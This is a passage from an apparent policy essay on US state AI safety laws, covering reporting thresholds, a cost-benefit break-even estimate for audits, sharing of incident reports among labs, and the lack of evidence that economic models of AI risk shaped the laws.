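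None of the three laws limits how fast companies develop AI. The 10²⁶ threshold determines who must report, and a company that crosses it may train its next model as fast as it likes. Like the White House Accord, the laws do not change the reward for speed. This also makes them safe for a state to adopt, because writing reports takes a lab little time and so gives a rival in another country almost no advantage. A strict limit on training in one state might move the training elsewhere.

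A legislature can defend such a law without estimating the value of the distant future. Suppose the reports and audits cost the labs a total of $50 million a year. If a life is valued at $10 million, they break even if they reduce the yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people by 0.05 percentage points.

Incident reports could be more useful if other labs learned from them, as Anthropic did from OpenAI's disclosure in the summer of 2026. Under the state laws, labs report to officials rather than to competitors, so what other labs learn depends on how quickly and fully officials share the reports. Illinois's audits might also eventually train the outside assessors that the proposed risk ceilings would need.

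### Where the record is silent

Global welfare models of AI have had no traceable effect on these laws. Jones's first paper on AI and extinction risk had been available for two years when Bommasani and colleagues finished their report, but the report's discussion of evidence takes a different approach. Bostrom's timing model appeared only after Newsom signed SB 53.

There is less evidence for New York and Illinois. Public summaries of their laws list duties, dates and penalties, and probably wouldn't mention an economic model even if it had persuaded a key legislator. A staff member may have read Jones or Gan and argued differently in a meeting as a result.

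Federal use of the social cost of carbon is easier to trace because a 1993 executive order requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules, and the agencies publish the results. Hahn and Ritz could check the social cost of carbon against these published analyses. State legislatures left no comparable analyses when they passed the AI laws.
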